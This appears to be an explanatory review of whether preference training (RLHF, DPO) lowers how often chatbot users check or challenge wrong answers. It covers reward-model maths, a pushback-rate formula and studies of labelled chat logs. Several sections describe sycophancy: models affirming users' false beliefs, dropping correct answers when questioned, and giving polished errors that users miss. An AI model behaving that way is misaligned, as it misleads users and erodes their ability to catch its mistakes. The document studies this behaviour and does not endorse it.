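# Does preference training reduce how often users push back on model answers?

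## The question and the background it needs

Preference training tunes a language model toward answers that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts they would rate highly. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers have needed some form of it to release a competitive chatbot since late 2023. It gives chatbots much of the warmth and polish that people now expect. Raters who cannot verify an answer have to judge it partly by how it looks, so a model trained on their choices may learn to produce answers that users question and correct less often, even when the answers are wrong. No study appears to have measured the whole effect of preference training on user pushback in real use.

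An assistant might tell a user, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." The user might then ask how to fill in the form, ask where the notice says that, or reply that the notice says Monday. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives this example without specifying which date is right, and calls the three replies accepting, checking and challenging. Accepting means going on with the answer without a visible check or objection. Checking means asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation without offering a competing answer, so "Are you sure?" counts. Challenging means disputing the answer, pointing to an error or proposing a correction.

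Pushback here means checking or challenging a model's answer. Biswas and Lin call this scrutiny, and it made up a little over a quarter of users' replies to checkable answers in the chat records they studied. The labels describe only what users typed. A user who seems to accept an answer may have checked it elsewhere, and one who asks the assistant to check may be satisfied when it repeats a wrong answer more confidently. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) uses "pushback" in the opposite sense, to mean a model correcting a user's false claim.

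### How preference training works

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with similar quiz questions. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer shows the model example questions with good answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers. The recipe that OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022, which Lambert treats as canonical, used roughly 10,000 examples in this stage.

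Then come the comparisons. The SFT model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one, which is far easier than writing a good answer from scratch. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this. The picks train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual way to fit it, which relies on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

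P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. It does so by minimizing, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

When the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that the chosen answer is preferred is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores strongly in its favor.

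This loss does not measure whether an answer is true. The reward model is trained on which answer a rater picked, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect, because it was only better than the alternative and both may have been wrong. If two answers give the same wrong deadline and a rater picks the one with the official-sounding attribution, that choice is still a valid training example.

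In the last step the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The whole pipeline goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from, the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, normally the SFT model. Training maximizes

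average r(answer) − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. The ideal solution has a compact form. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(r / β),

which means that training reweights answers the starting model could already have given. Say the starting model is equally likely to write "the official notice says Friday" and "I think Friday, but check the notice", and the reward model scores the official-sounding version one point higher. With β at 0.5, the tuned model will favour that version by about 7.4 to 1. The date is as wrong as before, and the user has lost the invitation to look it up.

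Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Under the ideal solution, the average of any bounded measure of a model's behaviour rises exactly when that measure has a positive covariance with the exponential weight, exp(r / β) in the notation above, among the starting model's own answers. They use the theorem to study agreement with users' false beliefs, but it also gives the condition under which preference training makes answers that are wrong in a way the reader will not catch more common. Whether real reward models meet this condition must be tested empirically, and practical algorithms only approximate the ideal solution.

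Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the ideal solution around. If the tuned probabilities follow from the rewards, one can also write the rewards in terms of the tuned probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt, and the pairwise loss becomes

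loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]),

where π is an answer's probability under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the starting model. Standard DPO works through a fixed set of pairs and widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. In practice it often lowers the probability of both, and of the rejected answer by more. For pushback the switch from RLHF to DPO probably matters less than the data, since a tilt in the pairs toward answers that look authoritative can enter the model either way.

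Much of the preference data no longer comes from people, though outsiders do not know the exact balance at the leading laboratories. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgment by an AI model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but passes systematic biases on to the model. Some developers skip the judging. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller one.

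Written principles are another source. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model revises answers to fit a stated principle, and a model also picks which of two answers fits the principles better. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is a current set of such principles. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it directly in training, including to rank responses.

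Laboratories also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Later recipes have put far more computing power into reinforcement learning. Training on checkable answers can reduce errors without a rater. A released model therefore differs from its base model for several reasons, and isolating the effect of preference training requires checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from just before and just after that stage.

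### How the question differs from sycophancy

Sycophancy is a known side effect of preference training, and it is easy to confuse with a fall in pushback. Shapira and colleagues define it as affirming a user's stated or implied stance when that stance conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. Their formal measure counts only prompts that convey a false stance, and it excludes the ordinary errors a model makes when the user has signalled no view. The applicant in the deadline example has no view about the date, so the assistant has no stance to affirm. The worry in that case is that the applicant will not check the answer.

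Research on sycophancy studies how models react to objections. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models on multiple-choice questions. After the model had answered, they sent a scripted message ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right.") and recorded how often it abandoned a correct answer. Base models largely kept their answers, while every checkpoint from after SFT or later training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model. Every base model already deferred to claims inside the original question, so that deference had a different origin. Because the researchers supplied the objection in every trial, the design cannot measure how often real users would have raised one.

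Sycophancy can lower pushback on its own, because users have little reason to object when the model endorses their mistaken beliefs. If a model yields easily, an objection can also make it abandon a right answer as well as correct a wrong one. In earlier experiments that Yao and colleagues review, chat models dropped a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items after a challenge, depending on the model and the wording.

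Preference training does not necessarily increase sycophancy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, stresses that the direction of the change depends on bias in the comparison data. The effect on pushback may also depend on that data. If raters check answers carefully and favour those that show their evidence, training on their comparisons could produce a model whose errors are easier to spot.

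### A formula for the pushback rate

Pushback can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes or because users catch fewer of them, and a single rate mixes the two. This identity separates them:

**pushback rate = e × look × detect × speak + (1 − e) × f**

Here e is the share of answers that are wrong. *Look* is the chance that a user examines a wrong answer, *detect* is the chance that a user who examines it finds the error, and *speak* is the chance that a user who finds the error says so. The product of these three is the challenge rate on wrong answers, and f is the rate at which users object to right answers. The formula fits checking less well, because a user who asks where the notice says Friday may not have found an error yet. For checking, *detect* has to mean noticing something that seems doubtful.

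A fall in e is desirable because users have fewer wrong answers to object to. A fall in look, detect or speak leaves the errors in place and weakens a protection against them. Look could fall because an answer sounds authoritative, or through complacency, the reduced monitoring that any usually reliable machine can cause. Detect would fall if a fluent justification hid the flaw. Speak could fall if a warm tone makes objecting feel rude, or if users fix the mistake themselves without mentioning it.

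A hypothetical example illustrates how little we can learn from the overall rate. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong. Users look for errors in 50% of these wrong answers, detect the error in 50% of the ones they check, and speak up about 60% of the errors they detect, so they challenge 15% of the wrong answers. Suppose also that f is 5%.

| Case | Wrong answers (e) | Challenge rate on wrong answers | Objections to right answers (f) | Pushback rate | Unchallenged wrong answers per 1,000 |
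|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 15% | 5% | 7% | 170 |
| Model makes fewer errors | 10% | 15% | 5% | 6% | 85 |
| Errors become harder to find | 20% | 10% | 5% | 6% | 180 |
| Users object less to right answers | 20% | 15% | 3.75% | 6% | 170 |

The pushback rate falls from 7% to 6% if the model makes half as many errors, or if users detect a third of its errors instead of half. The first change halves the number of undetected errors, while the second increases it, so counting replies alone can't show which happened. Real training could change several of these factors at once, for instance by reducing errors while making the remaining ones harder to detect.

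A fall in f is often harmless, since a clearer answer should draw fewer mistaken objections. But users cannot know in advance which answers are right, so someone who stops asking for sources on right answers has probably stopped asking on wrong ones too. This means f and look are likely to move together.

A user's objection is sometimes the last check before an error has consequences. Biswas and Lin cite *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court sanctioned attorneys who had submitted fictitious cases generated by an AI system. A search for the cases before filing would have shown that they didn't exist.

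Developers may also learn from objections. Lambert suggests that reactions such as regenerating an answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message could help to tune future models, though he warns that a more specific reward risks making training less stable. This depends on people reacting to bad answers. If users stop complaining about wrong answers, a developer who relies on these signals may mistake the calmer conversations for a sign that the answers have improved.

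## Deciding what counts as pushback and counting it

Measuring how often users push back requires deciding which replies count. A user who asks "Why Friday?" could be demanding evidence or just curious. Sociologists were sorting replies like this long before chatbots, because listeners often have trouble with what someone has just said. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk in detail, call the ways people deal with this trouble "repair."

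### How people handle trouble in conversation

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, separated starting a repair from completing it. A listener who says "Huh?" or "Who?" has started one, and the speaker usually completes it by repeating or changing the words. In one of their recordings, a speaker says it is about three o'clock, and the listener asks what time it is. The speaker says three again, less surely. The listener says they thought it was earlier, and the speaker changes the time to two. The listener apparently had a doubt from the start but left the correction to the speaker.

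Listeners rarely correct a speaker outright. They often phrase a correction as a question ("Y'mean narrow?") or a joke. They also tend to wait until the speaker has finished, and sometimes a moment longer, which gives the speaker another chance to fix the problem. Schegloff and colleagues call this pattern a preference for self-correction. They use "preference" for a regularity in how turns follow one another and make no claim about what people want.

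In conversation between people, speakers repair words that had nothing wrong with them, and listeners let audible errors go by. Someone who understands a remark well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to carry on, and people overwhelmingly carry on. So if chatbot users let most wrong answers pass, that alone does not show that preference training has made them less alert.

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, counted how often listeners start a repair. They filmed relatives and friends talking in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of talk they found 2,053 cases, about one every 1.4 minutes. Three forms made up 92% of cases in the average language: an open signal ("Huh?"), a question about one part of the remark ("Who?") and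 a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). In every language people tended to choose the most specific form they could. They were more likely to use an open signal when they had trouble hearing, with an estimated chance of 78% when there was noise and 39% in ordinary conditions.

### What carries over to a chat with a model

The three spoken forms have close equivalents in chat. "Are you sure?" doesn't specify the problem, "Where does the notice say Friday?" points to one part of the answer, and "Isn't it Monday?" proposes a replacement. Listeners usually start a repair in the next turn, so the user's next message is the natural place to look for pushback. But *Repair*, a review of the field, notes that analysts have since found listeners starting repairs after that turn. A count of immediate replies would miss a user who tries some code and reports three messages later that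 it fails.

The spoken rate is no benchmark for chat, because much repair in speech deals with mishearing, and a chat user can reread the answer. Chat also lacks the pause in which a speaker might notice a mistake, since the answer arrives complete and the user's silence won't prompt the model to correct it. Users can also leave, search the web or start a new conversation without saying anything, which would be awkward face to face. Even between people, repair seems to follow the sequence less closely in writing. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that Reddit users often start repairs that nobody completes.

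Models respond very differently when a user objects. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models about 5,100 mathematics problems, half of them unsolvable. They then followed up with "Are you sure?", a question that quoted the model's answer back, or "Shouldn't it be 36?", where 36 was never right. On the solvable problems, GPT-4o kept over 99% of its right answers but also more than 70% of its wrong ones. A DeepSeek model corrected at least 62% of its wrong answers, but after a bare "Are you sure?" it kept only 57% of its right ones. Users who find that questioning an answer achieves nothing, or makes things worse, have a reason to stop, so pushback could fall even if the answers sounded no more trustworthy than before.

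Schegloff and colleagues noticed a likely exception to the reluctance to correct others. Adults correct children fairly freely, and perhaps anyone who is still learning. People may once have treated clumsy chatbots as learners too, in which case they would correct a more polished chatbot less often. This is speculation, but it shows how a change in a chatbot's manner could reduce challenges without changing what users believe.

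### Sorting half a million replies

Biswas and Lin applied a scheme for chat to 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs come from 98,007 conversations in two collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly, of which Biswas and Lin used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations recorded with users' consent. The pairs leave out any answer the user didn't reply to, whether the user left satisfied or gave up in disgust. This excludes some invisible failures, in which the model fails and the user gives no overt sign.

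A pair then qualifies only if the answer contains a checkable claim or a recommendation and the reply engages with it. A request for a second poem after a first one would not qualify, and neither would a bare "ok", because its meaning is too unclear. About three-quarters of the pairs qualified, 368,644 in all.

Each qualifying reply gets one label: accepting, checking or challenging. A question about how to carry out the advice counts as accepting because it builds on the answer. A correction counts as challenging even if the user is mistaken. If a reply fits more than one label, challenging takes precedence over checking, and checking over accepting.

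Suppose an assistant has told someone that cooked rice keeps for six days in the fridge. These rules would classify three invented replies as follows.

| Reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Where does six days come from?" | Checking | It asks for grounds and offers no other figure. |
| "The packet says one day. What's your source?" | Challenging | It contains both a correction and a request for evidence, and the correction takes precedence. |
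| "Six days?" | Probably checking | It seems to ask for confirmation, but other readings are possible. |

Repeating part of a remark as a question is a standard way to start a repair in speech, where tone of voice helps the listener interpret it. In text, "Six days?" could be a request for confirmation, a polite hint that the figure is wrong, or delight that the leftovers will last until the weekend. Checking and challenging both count as pushback, so changing the label from checking to challenging would leave the pushback rate the same, while changing it to accepting would lower the rate. The boundary between accepting and checking therefore matters most for the overall count.

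### How far to trust the labels

A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, labelled each pair using fixed instructions and settings meant to make its output repeatable. For each pair, it received up to 2,500 characters of earlier conversation, 5,000 of the answer and 4,000 of the reply. One person then reviewed 650 of the pairs without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels.

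Those figures measure precision, the share of the model's labels that the reviewer judged correct. The reviewer's sample was not designed to catch misses, so it can't be used to measure recall, the share of all real checks and challenges that the model found. The model could have missed many, because its precision was weaker for replies it labelled as accepting. Those make up about 71% of qualifying replies, so an error rate of 19% affects between 13 and 14 of every 100 qualifying replies. If all of these were really checks or challenges, the true pushback rate would be around 40%, compared with the 28.7% that Biswas and Lin report. That is an extreme case, since some of the mislabelled replies probably did not qualify at all.

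No second person coded the same pairs, so it is unknown whether two people would agree on, say, which replies are requests for confirmation and which are polite corrections. A labelling error that affects both models equally matters less for comparing them than for stating an absolute rate, but it becomes a serious problem if it differs between the models. For example, if users of the preference-trained model object more politely, a labeller that misses polite objections will count less pushback for that model even if its users object just as often.

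### How often users push back

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the qualifying answers: 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. As a share of all labelled pairs, including those that did not qualify, the figure is about 22%. The gap between the collections is hard to interpret because people choose which conversations to share publicly, and they may be more likely to share an argument with a chatbot than a routine request.

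Pushback clusters in particular conversations. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, the top tenth had pushback in more than 70% of those exchanges. A user's next reply was a check or a challenge 18% of the time after accepting an answer and 45% of the time after a challenge. One objection might provoke another, or some conversations might be contentious from start to finish. To separate these explanations, Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation. About three-quarters of the extra repetition of challenges remained after the shuffling, so most of it reflects differences between conversations.

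This clustering limits how much a large count can tell us. Biswas and Lin put the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in pushback that lies between conversations, at about 0.21. When every conversation contributes m replies, a standard formula says that clustering inflates the variance of an average by

1 + (m − 1) × 0.21.

With ten replies per conversation, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of about 2.9, so 1,000 replies from 100 conversations provide roughly as much information as 350 independent ones. When comparing two models, having many conversations, ideally from many users, therefore matters more than having long ones.

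Biswas and Lin also classified each conversation by the task in its first message. The share of conversations in that top tenth was 14.0% for technical help, 12.4% for seeking information and 5.2% for writing. These figures do not adjust for other differences, but the order makes sense because users can more easily notice that a program has crashed than that a cover letter is mediocre.

Users push back even more on coding agents, which write and run code for them. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log them. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and they interrupted it in another 4.5%. These users were early adopters, and many were exacting about how they wanted things done. They kept more of what the agent produced in sessions where it wrote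 nearly all the committed code than in sessions where the user and agent both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean the agent's output was better or that users checked it less.

A change in the mix of tasks could therefore move a chatbot's pushback rate more than a change in its training. Within WildChat, the rate ranged from 20.1% for an early 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to 34.8% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The later model drew more pushback, not less, as one would expect if each new generation reduced it. But people may have brought the later model harder problems or expected more of it, and Biswas and Lin did not adjust these rates for such differences.

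### Other ways of counting

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, count something broader. They use a scheme with one category for positive feedback, such as praise, and four for negative feedback:

- rephrasing the request to get a better answer
- saying that the answer was wrong, without a correction
- saying that it was wrong and how to fix it
- asking for information that the answer left out.

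The two categories about wrong answers correspond closely to challenging. The other two mostly do not count as pushback in Biswas and Lin's sense. Liu and colleagues' example of feedback is a user who asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot. The request implies that the plot fell short but does not question its accuracy. "Are you sure?", which Biswas and Lin treat as a clear example of a check, does not clearly fit any of the four categories.

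Feedback is very common under the broader definition. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations, 34 of them from WildChat. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations, which tests human agreement better than a single reviewer can. Their chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 for sorting messages into positive, negative and no feedback, and 0.60 for all the categories. Automatic detection did much worse, with GPT-4o-mini finding only 36% of the messages with feedback when it labelled whole conversations. This shows that an automated count can miss many replies, although it does not tell us the recall of Biswas and Lin's labels, because it comes from an older, small model and a broader definition of feedback.

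Liu and colleagues also tested whether negative feedback shows where a model most needs to improve. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback, trained two smaller models on the rewrites, and compared this with training on rewrites of randomly chosen answers. Using the answers with negative feedback gave better results in only some comparisons on a benchmark of short, hand-written questions, and in none on harder questions from real users. Negative feedback is therefore an unreliable sign that the answer before it was unusually bad.

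Tone is another measure of pushback. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had a language model rate the sentiment of messages that 372 Google developers sent to a coding assistant. About 7% of messages were negative and 1% positive, while the developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns. Sentiment reveals far more reactions than the buttons do, but it misses calm corrections such as "I think the notice says Monday". As Nam and colleagues note, a developer can also be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

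| Source | Who was talking to what | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and Lin | The public and general chatbots | Checking or challenging, out of qualifying replies | 28.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | WildChat users and ChatGPT | Any feedback, out of second messages | 88% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers and coding agents | Corrections, rejections and failure reports, out of user turns | 45.7% |
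| Nam and colleagues | Google developers and a coding assistant | Negative tone, out of user turns | 7% |

The shares range from 7% to 88%, and much of that range comes from differences in how pushback is defined. A claim that pushback has fallen means little unless both measurements use the same definition, denominator and labelling method. Biswas and Lin's categories fit best for studying whether users catch wrong answers, because they separate doubts about an answer from requests for more work.

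### What predicts pushback

If authoritative wording keeps users from pushing back, answers that invoke authority should draw fewer checks and challenges. Biswas and Lin looked for phrases that appeal to research, experts or reports, and found them in 31.9% of the qualifying answers. Only 1.33% contained a web address, so most appeals to authority came without a link, at least in the surviving records.

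They then compared answers with and without each feature, adjusting for the topic and purpose of the conversation, the position of the exchange within it, the length of the answer and the model. Their measure is a relative risk ratio. A value of 1.18 for checking means the ratio of checks to acceptances was 18% higher when the feature was present. If users checked 20 answers for every 100 they accepted when the feature was absent, they would check about 24 when it was present.

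| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Hedge or expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expression of confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Suggestion to verify the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Appeals to authority and hedges were both associated with slightly more pushback. Confident phrasing was associated with slightly more challenging, but the estimate for checking was too imprecise to distinguish from no association. Only refusals stand out, and users have an obvious reason to argue after a refusal.

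Wording also predicted little overall. Biswas and Lin measured how well different sets of variables predicted a reply's label in conversations held back from the analysis, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features of the answer scored 0.551. The topic, purpose and position in the conversation scored 0.592, and all the variables together reached only 0.621, so most of what makes a user object lies outside them.

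Pushback may depend partly on whether the assistant contradicts the user. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) examined WildChat conversations in which users had stated a position. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant clearly disputed their position, compared with 8.2% after it endorsed their position. Whether the assistant was right made less difference. When it disputed the user, pushback was 19% if a language model judged the assistant correct and 24% if it judged the assistant incorrect. A second model's judgments on a subset of these conversations gave a wider gap, 14% against 27%, so it is uncertain how much correctness matters. Huang's definition of pushback also includes insisting on one's own position, and the automated judge found only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate public test set. Still, the pattern suggests that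 people defend their own views more readily than they catch a model's errors, and it fits the idea that sycophancy alone can lower pushback.

### Why these correlations cannot settle the question

In the pooled data, the ratios for challenging are slightly above 1 for both appeals to authority and expressions of confidence, and the large sample makes them fairly precise. This is evidence against the simple idea that confident, authoritative wording keeps users from challenging answers, which would put both ratios clearly below 1.

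These results can't rule out that appeals to experts make users less likely to challenge errors, though, because nobody assigned the wording at random or checked which answers were wrong. Assistants may appeal to experts mostly on difficult or disputed questions, where they also make more mistakes. Suppose authoritative answers are wrong 30% of the time and users challenge 20% of those errors, while plain answers are wrong 15% of the time and users challenge 30% of those errors. Leaving aside objections to right answers, users would challenge 6% of the authoritative answers and 4.5% of the plain ones, even though they let a larger share of the authoritative answers' errors through.

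The cues are hard to detect. Biswas and Lin found them by matching phrases. When a reviewer checked about 20 flagged answers for each cue, only 67% of those flagged for appealing to authority actually did so. Random mistakes like these tend to pull a ratio toward 1, so they could hide a modest effect in either direction.

Biswas and Lin's model-by-model results also complicate the pooled ones. Confident phrasing was associated with less pushback in six of the 11 models for which they could make estimates, and with more in none. Appeals to authority were associated with more pushback in four and with less in none. They treat these comparisons as exploratory, and the results depend on how they grouped the models. Still, it remains possible that a confident tone discourages objections, while users respond to a mention of experts by asking which experts.

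Even with perfect labels, another difficulty would remain, because the collections contain conversations with commercial assistants that had almost certainly all been through preference training. Although comparing confident and hedged answers from the same assistant can help show how wording is related to pushback, it cannot reveal an effect that training had on both answers, such as a warm tone or a tidy structure that makes every answer look finished.

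## Telling fewer errors from fewer objections

Even if every reply were labeled correctly, a fall in objections could mean that the model makes fewer errors or that users miss more of them, as the pushback formula shows. Working through 1,000 answers suggests how an investigator could tell the two apart.

Suppose an old model gets 300 of the 1,000 answers wrong. Users examine 80% of the wrong answers, find the error in 62.5% of those they examine, and speak up about 60% of the errors they find. The challenge rate on wrong answers is therefore

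0.8 × 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.30,

which means that users challenge 90 of the 300. They also object to 4% of the 700 right answers, or 28, so the investigator counts 118 objections.

One possible replacement gets only 100 answers wrong, and its users behave as before. Another still gets 300 wrong, but its errors are so plausible that users find only 25% of the ones they examine.

| Model | Wrong answers | Challenge rate on wrong answers | Objections to wrong answers | Objections to right answers | All objections | Unchallenged errors |
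|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 300 | 30% | 90 | 28 | 118 | 210 |
| More accurate model | 100 | 30% | 30 | 36 | 66 | 70 |
| Model with harder-to-find errors | 300 | 12% | 36 | 28 | 64 | 264 |

Users raise 66 and 64 objections to the two new models, a difference that chance alone could easily produce, but they leave 70 errors unchallenged with one model and 264 with the other.

Checking whether the objections were justified doesn't help much. Of the objections to the old model, 76% were justified, compared with 45% for the more accurate model and 56% for the one with harder-to-find errors. The more accurate model has the lowest percentage because it gives users fewer wrong answers to object to, so a larger share of their objections are to right answers.

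The two models differ in how often they are wrong when nobody objects. About 7% of these answers are wrong for the more accurate model and 28% for the other. The investigator can therefore separate the two cases by fact-checking a modest random sample of these answers, such as 100 from each model.

To calculate the challenge rate, investigators must decide which answers are wrong without looking at how users replied. If they take objections as a hint of error, they will tend to miss the errors that users also missed. Leaving those errors out of the denominator makes users seem more alert than they are.

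Even a correctly measured challenge rate can fall for a harmless reason. Suppose half of the old model's 300 errors are blatant and half are subtle, and users challenge 50% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. That gives 75 plus 15 challenges, the same 90 as before. If a new model makes 20 blatant errors and 80 subtle ones, users will challenge 10 plus 8, and the rate drops from 30% to 18%. Users are as careful as before and subtle errors are no harder to spot, but subtle errors now make up 80% of the total instead of half. Developers who fix blatant errors first would tend to produce this pattern, so a fair comparison needs errors of similar kind and difficulty from both models.

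### How often real errors go unchallenged

Real conversations don't come with correct answers to check the model's replies against. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to judge 100,000 English conversations from WildChat between people and GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, dating from April 2023 to May 2024. They left out immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit.

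The models found some kind of failure in 62,557 of the conversations. In 79% of these the failure was invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of it. In 12% it was visible because the user corrected the model, showed frustration, restated the request or reacted similarly. The remaining 9% were mixed because the user reacted to one failure and missed another.

Potts and Sudhof count much more than wrong answers as failure. They sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and a conversation could belong to several. The most common was "the walkaway," in which the conversation stops with the user's problem unsolved. In "the silent mismatch," the model answers a plausible but different question from the one the user meant. In "the confidence trap," it gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Each of these three was more common than visible failure. Only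 the confidence trap closely matches the worry about preference training; a user who walks away, for instance, may well have spotted the error.

Three models first tagged each turn of a conversation, using 50 signals about the assistant (such as a factual error) and 13 about the user (such as a correction). Claude Opus 4.6 then classified the conversation from a short report of these tags, without seeing the conversation. This made the labels more consistent. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on the type of failure, or its absence, in 94% of cases when they worked from the reports and 86% when they read the transcripts.

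That 94% agreement is limited evidence that the labels are accurate, because both models read the same reports and would tend to agree even where the tags were wrong. Agreement on the tags themselves is more informative. Corrected for chance, it was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the assistant, but only 0.49 for whether the assistant had made a factual error. Potts and Sudhof reviewed conversations by hand while developing the categories, but they give no accuracy score for the final labels against human judgments. If the labels are too strict, some "invisible failures" are good answers that users were right to accept.

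The bigger problem is that 63% of conversations contain only one user message. A user who never wrote again can't have objected in writing, so a failure there counts as invisible whatever the user thought of it. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with more than one turn, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%. If every single-turn failure counts as invisible, that drop implies that nearly three-quarters of the invisible failures came from single-turn conversations.

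The 50% figure has the opposite bias. A complaint turns a one-message conversation into a longer one, so restricting the count to longer conversations keeps everyone who complained and drops many who said nothing. The figure also counts whole conversations, so a single reaction can make several failures count as visible or mixed. Neither number, then, measures how often users challenge wrong answers or how many users noticed the problem.

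Where users could respond, whether failures were visible seems to have depended on the subject. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, which fits the frequent pushback on technical help that Biswas and Lin found. Potts and Sudhof add that many users in this field are experts, and they worry more about subjects with few visible failures, because mistakes there may be found only through an analysis like theirs.

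#### The re-run with newer models

These conversations are old, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 single-turn requests. They report that the failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, and that the vast majority of the remaining failures were invisible.

The second result is almost no evidence about users' behavior, because no user saw the new answers. The only user message in each conversation was the original request, which someone had sent to a different model about two years earlier. Nobody could have objected to the new answers, so the failures were bound to look invisible. The re-run can measure the error rate in the pushback formula, but not whether people look for errors, detect them or speak up.

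A large drop in errors is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus 4.6 can reliably find failures in the original conversations because it is far more capable than the models that took part in them. It lost that advantage in the re-run, where it judged its own answers and those of similarly capable models. The starting failure rate is also puzzling, because the percentages for the main sample imply that nearly 60% of single-turn conversations failed, well above the 41.7% reported for the 2,000.

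#### Two smaller studies with human judges

In *WaLLM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and analyzed its first 96 users, recruited from Pakistan, Sudan and African diaspora communities in the United States. One researcher rated the answers to a sample of about 360 queries, and a second checked the ratings. About 9% of the answers were unacceptable, mostly because they were inaccurate or gave outdated information without a warning. Users left nearly two-thirds of these unchallenged.

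That puts the challenge rate at a little over a third, close to the 30% in the example above, but the estimate is based on only about 32 answers (9% of 360), of which users challenged perhaps 11. If those answers were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The real uncertainty is larger because 6% of the users sent 80% of the queries, so the answers weren't independent.

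Eltigani and colleagues also defined pushback broadly. They included rephrasing a question, asking for a new answer, and pressing a "Get Better Answer" button that passed the question to a more powerful model. The button was popular, so some users who pressed it after a bad answer were probably just curious. Under a stricter definition, even more of the errors would count as unchallenged.

Most of the unchallenged errors came well into users' histories, so people probably didn't let them pass just because they were still playing with a new chatbot. Another possible explanation is the topics of the bad answers, which included current news, product details and the chatbot's own design. Someone who asks about the news because they haven't seen it is unlikely to notice that the answer is out of date. In such cases, the low challenge rate may reflect what users know more than how the answer was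 written.

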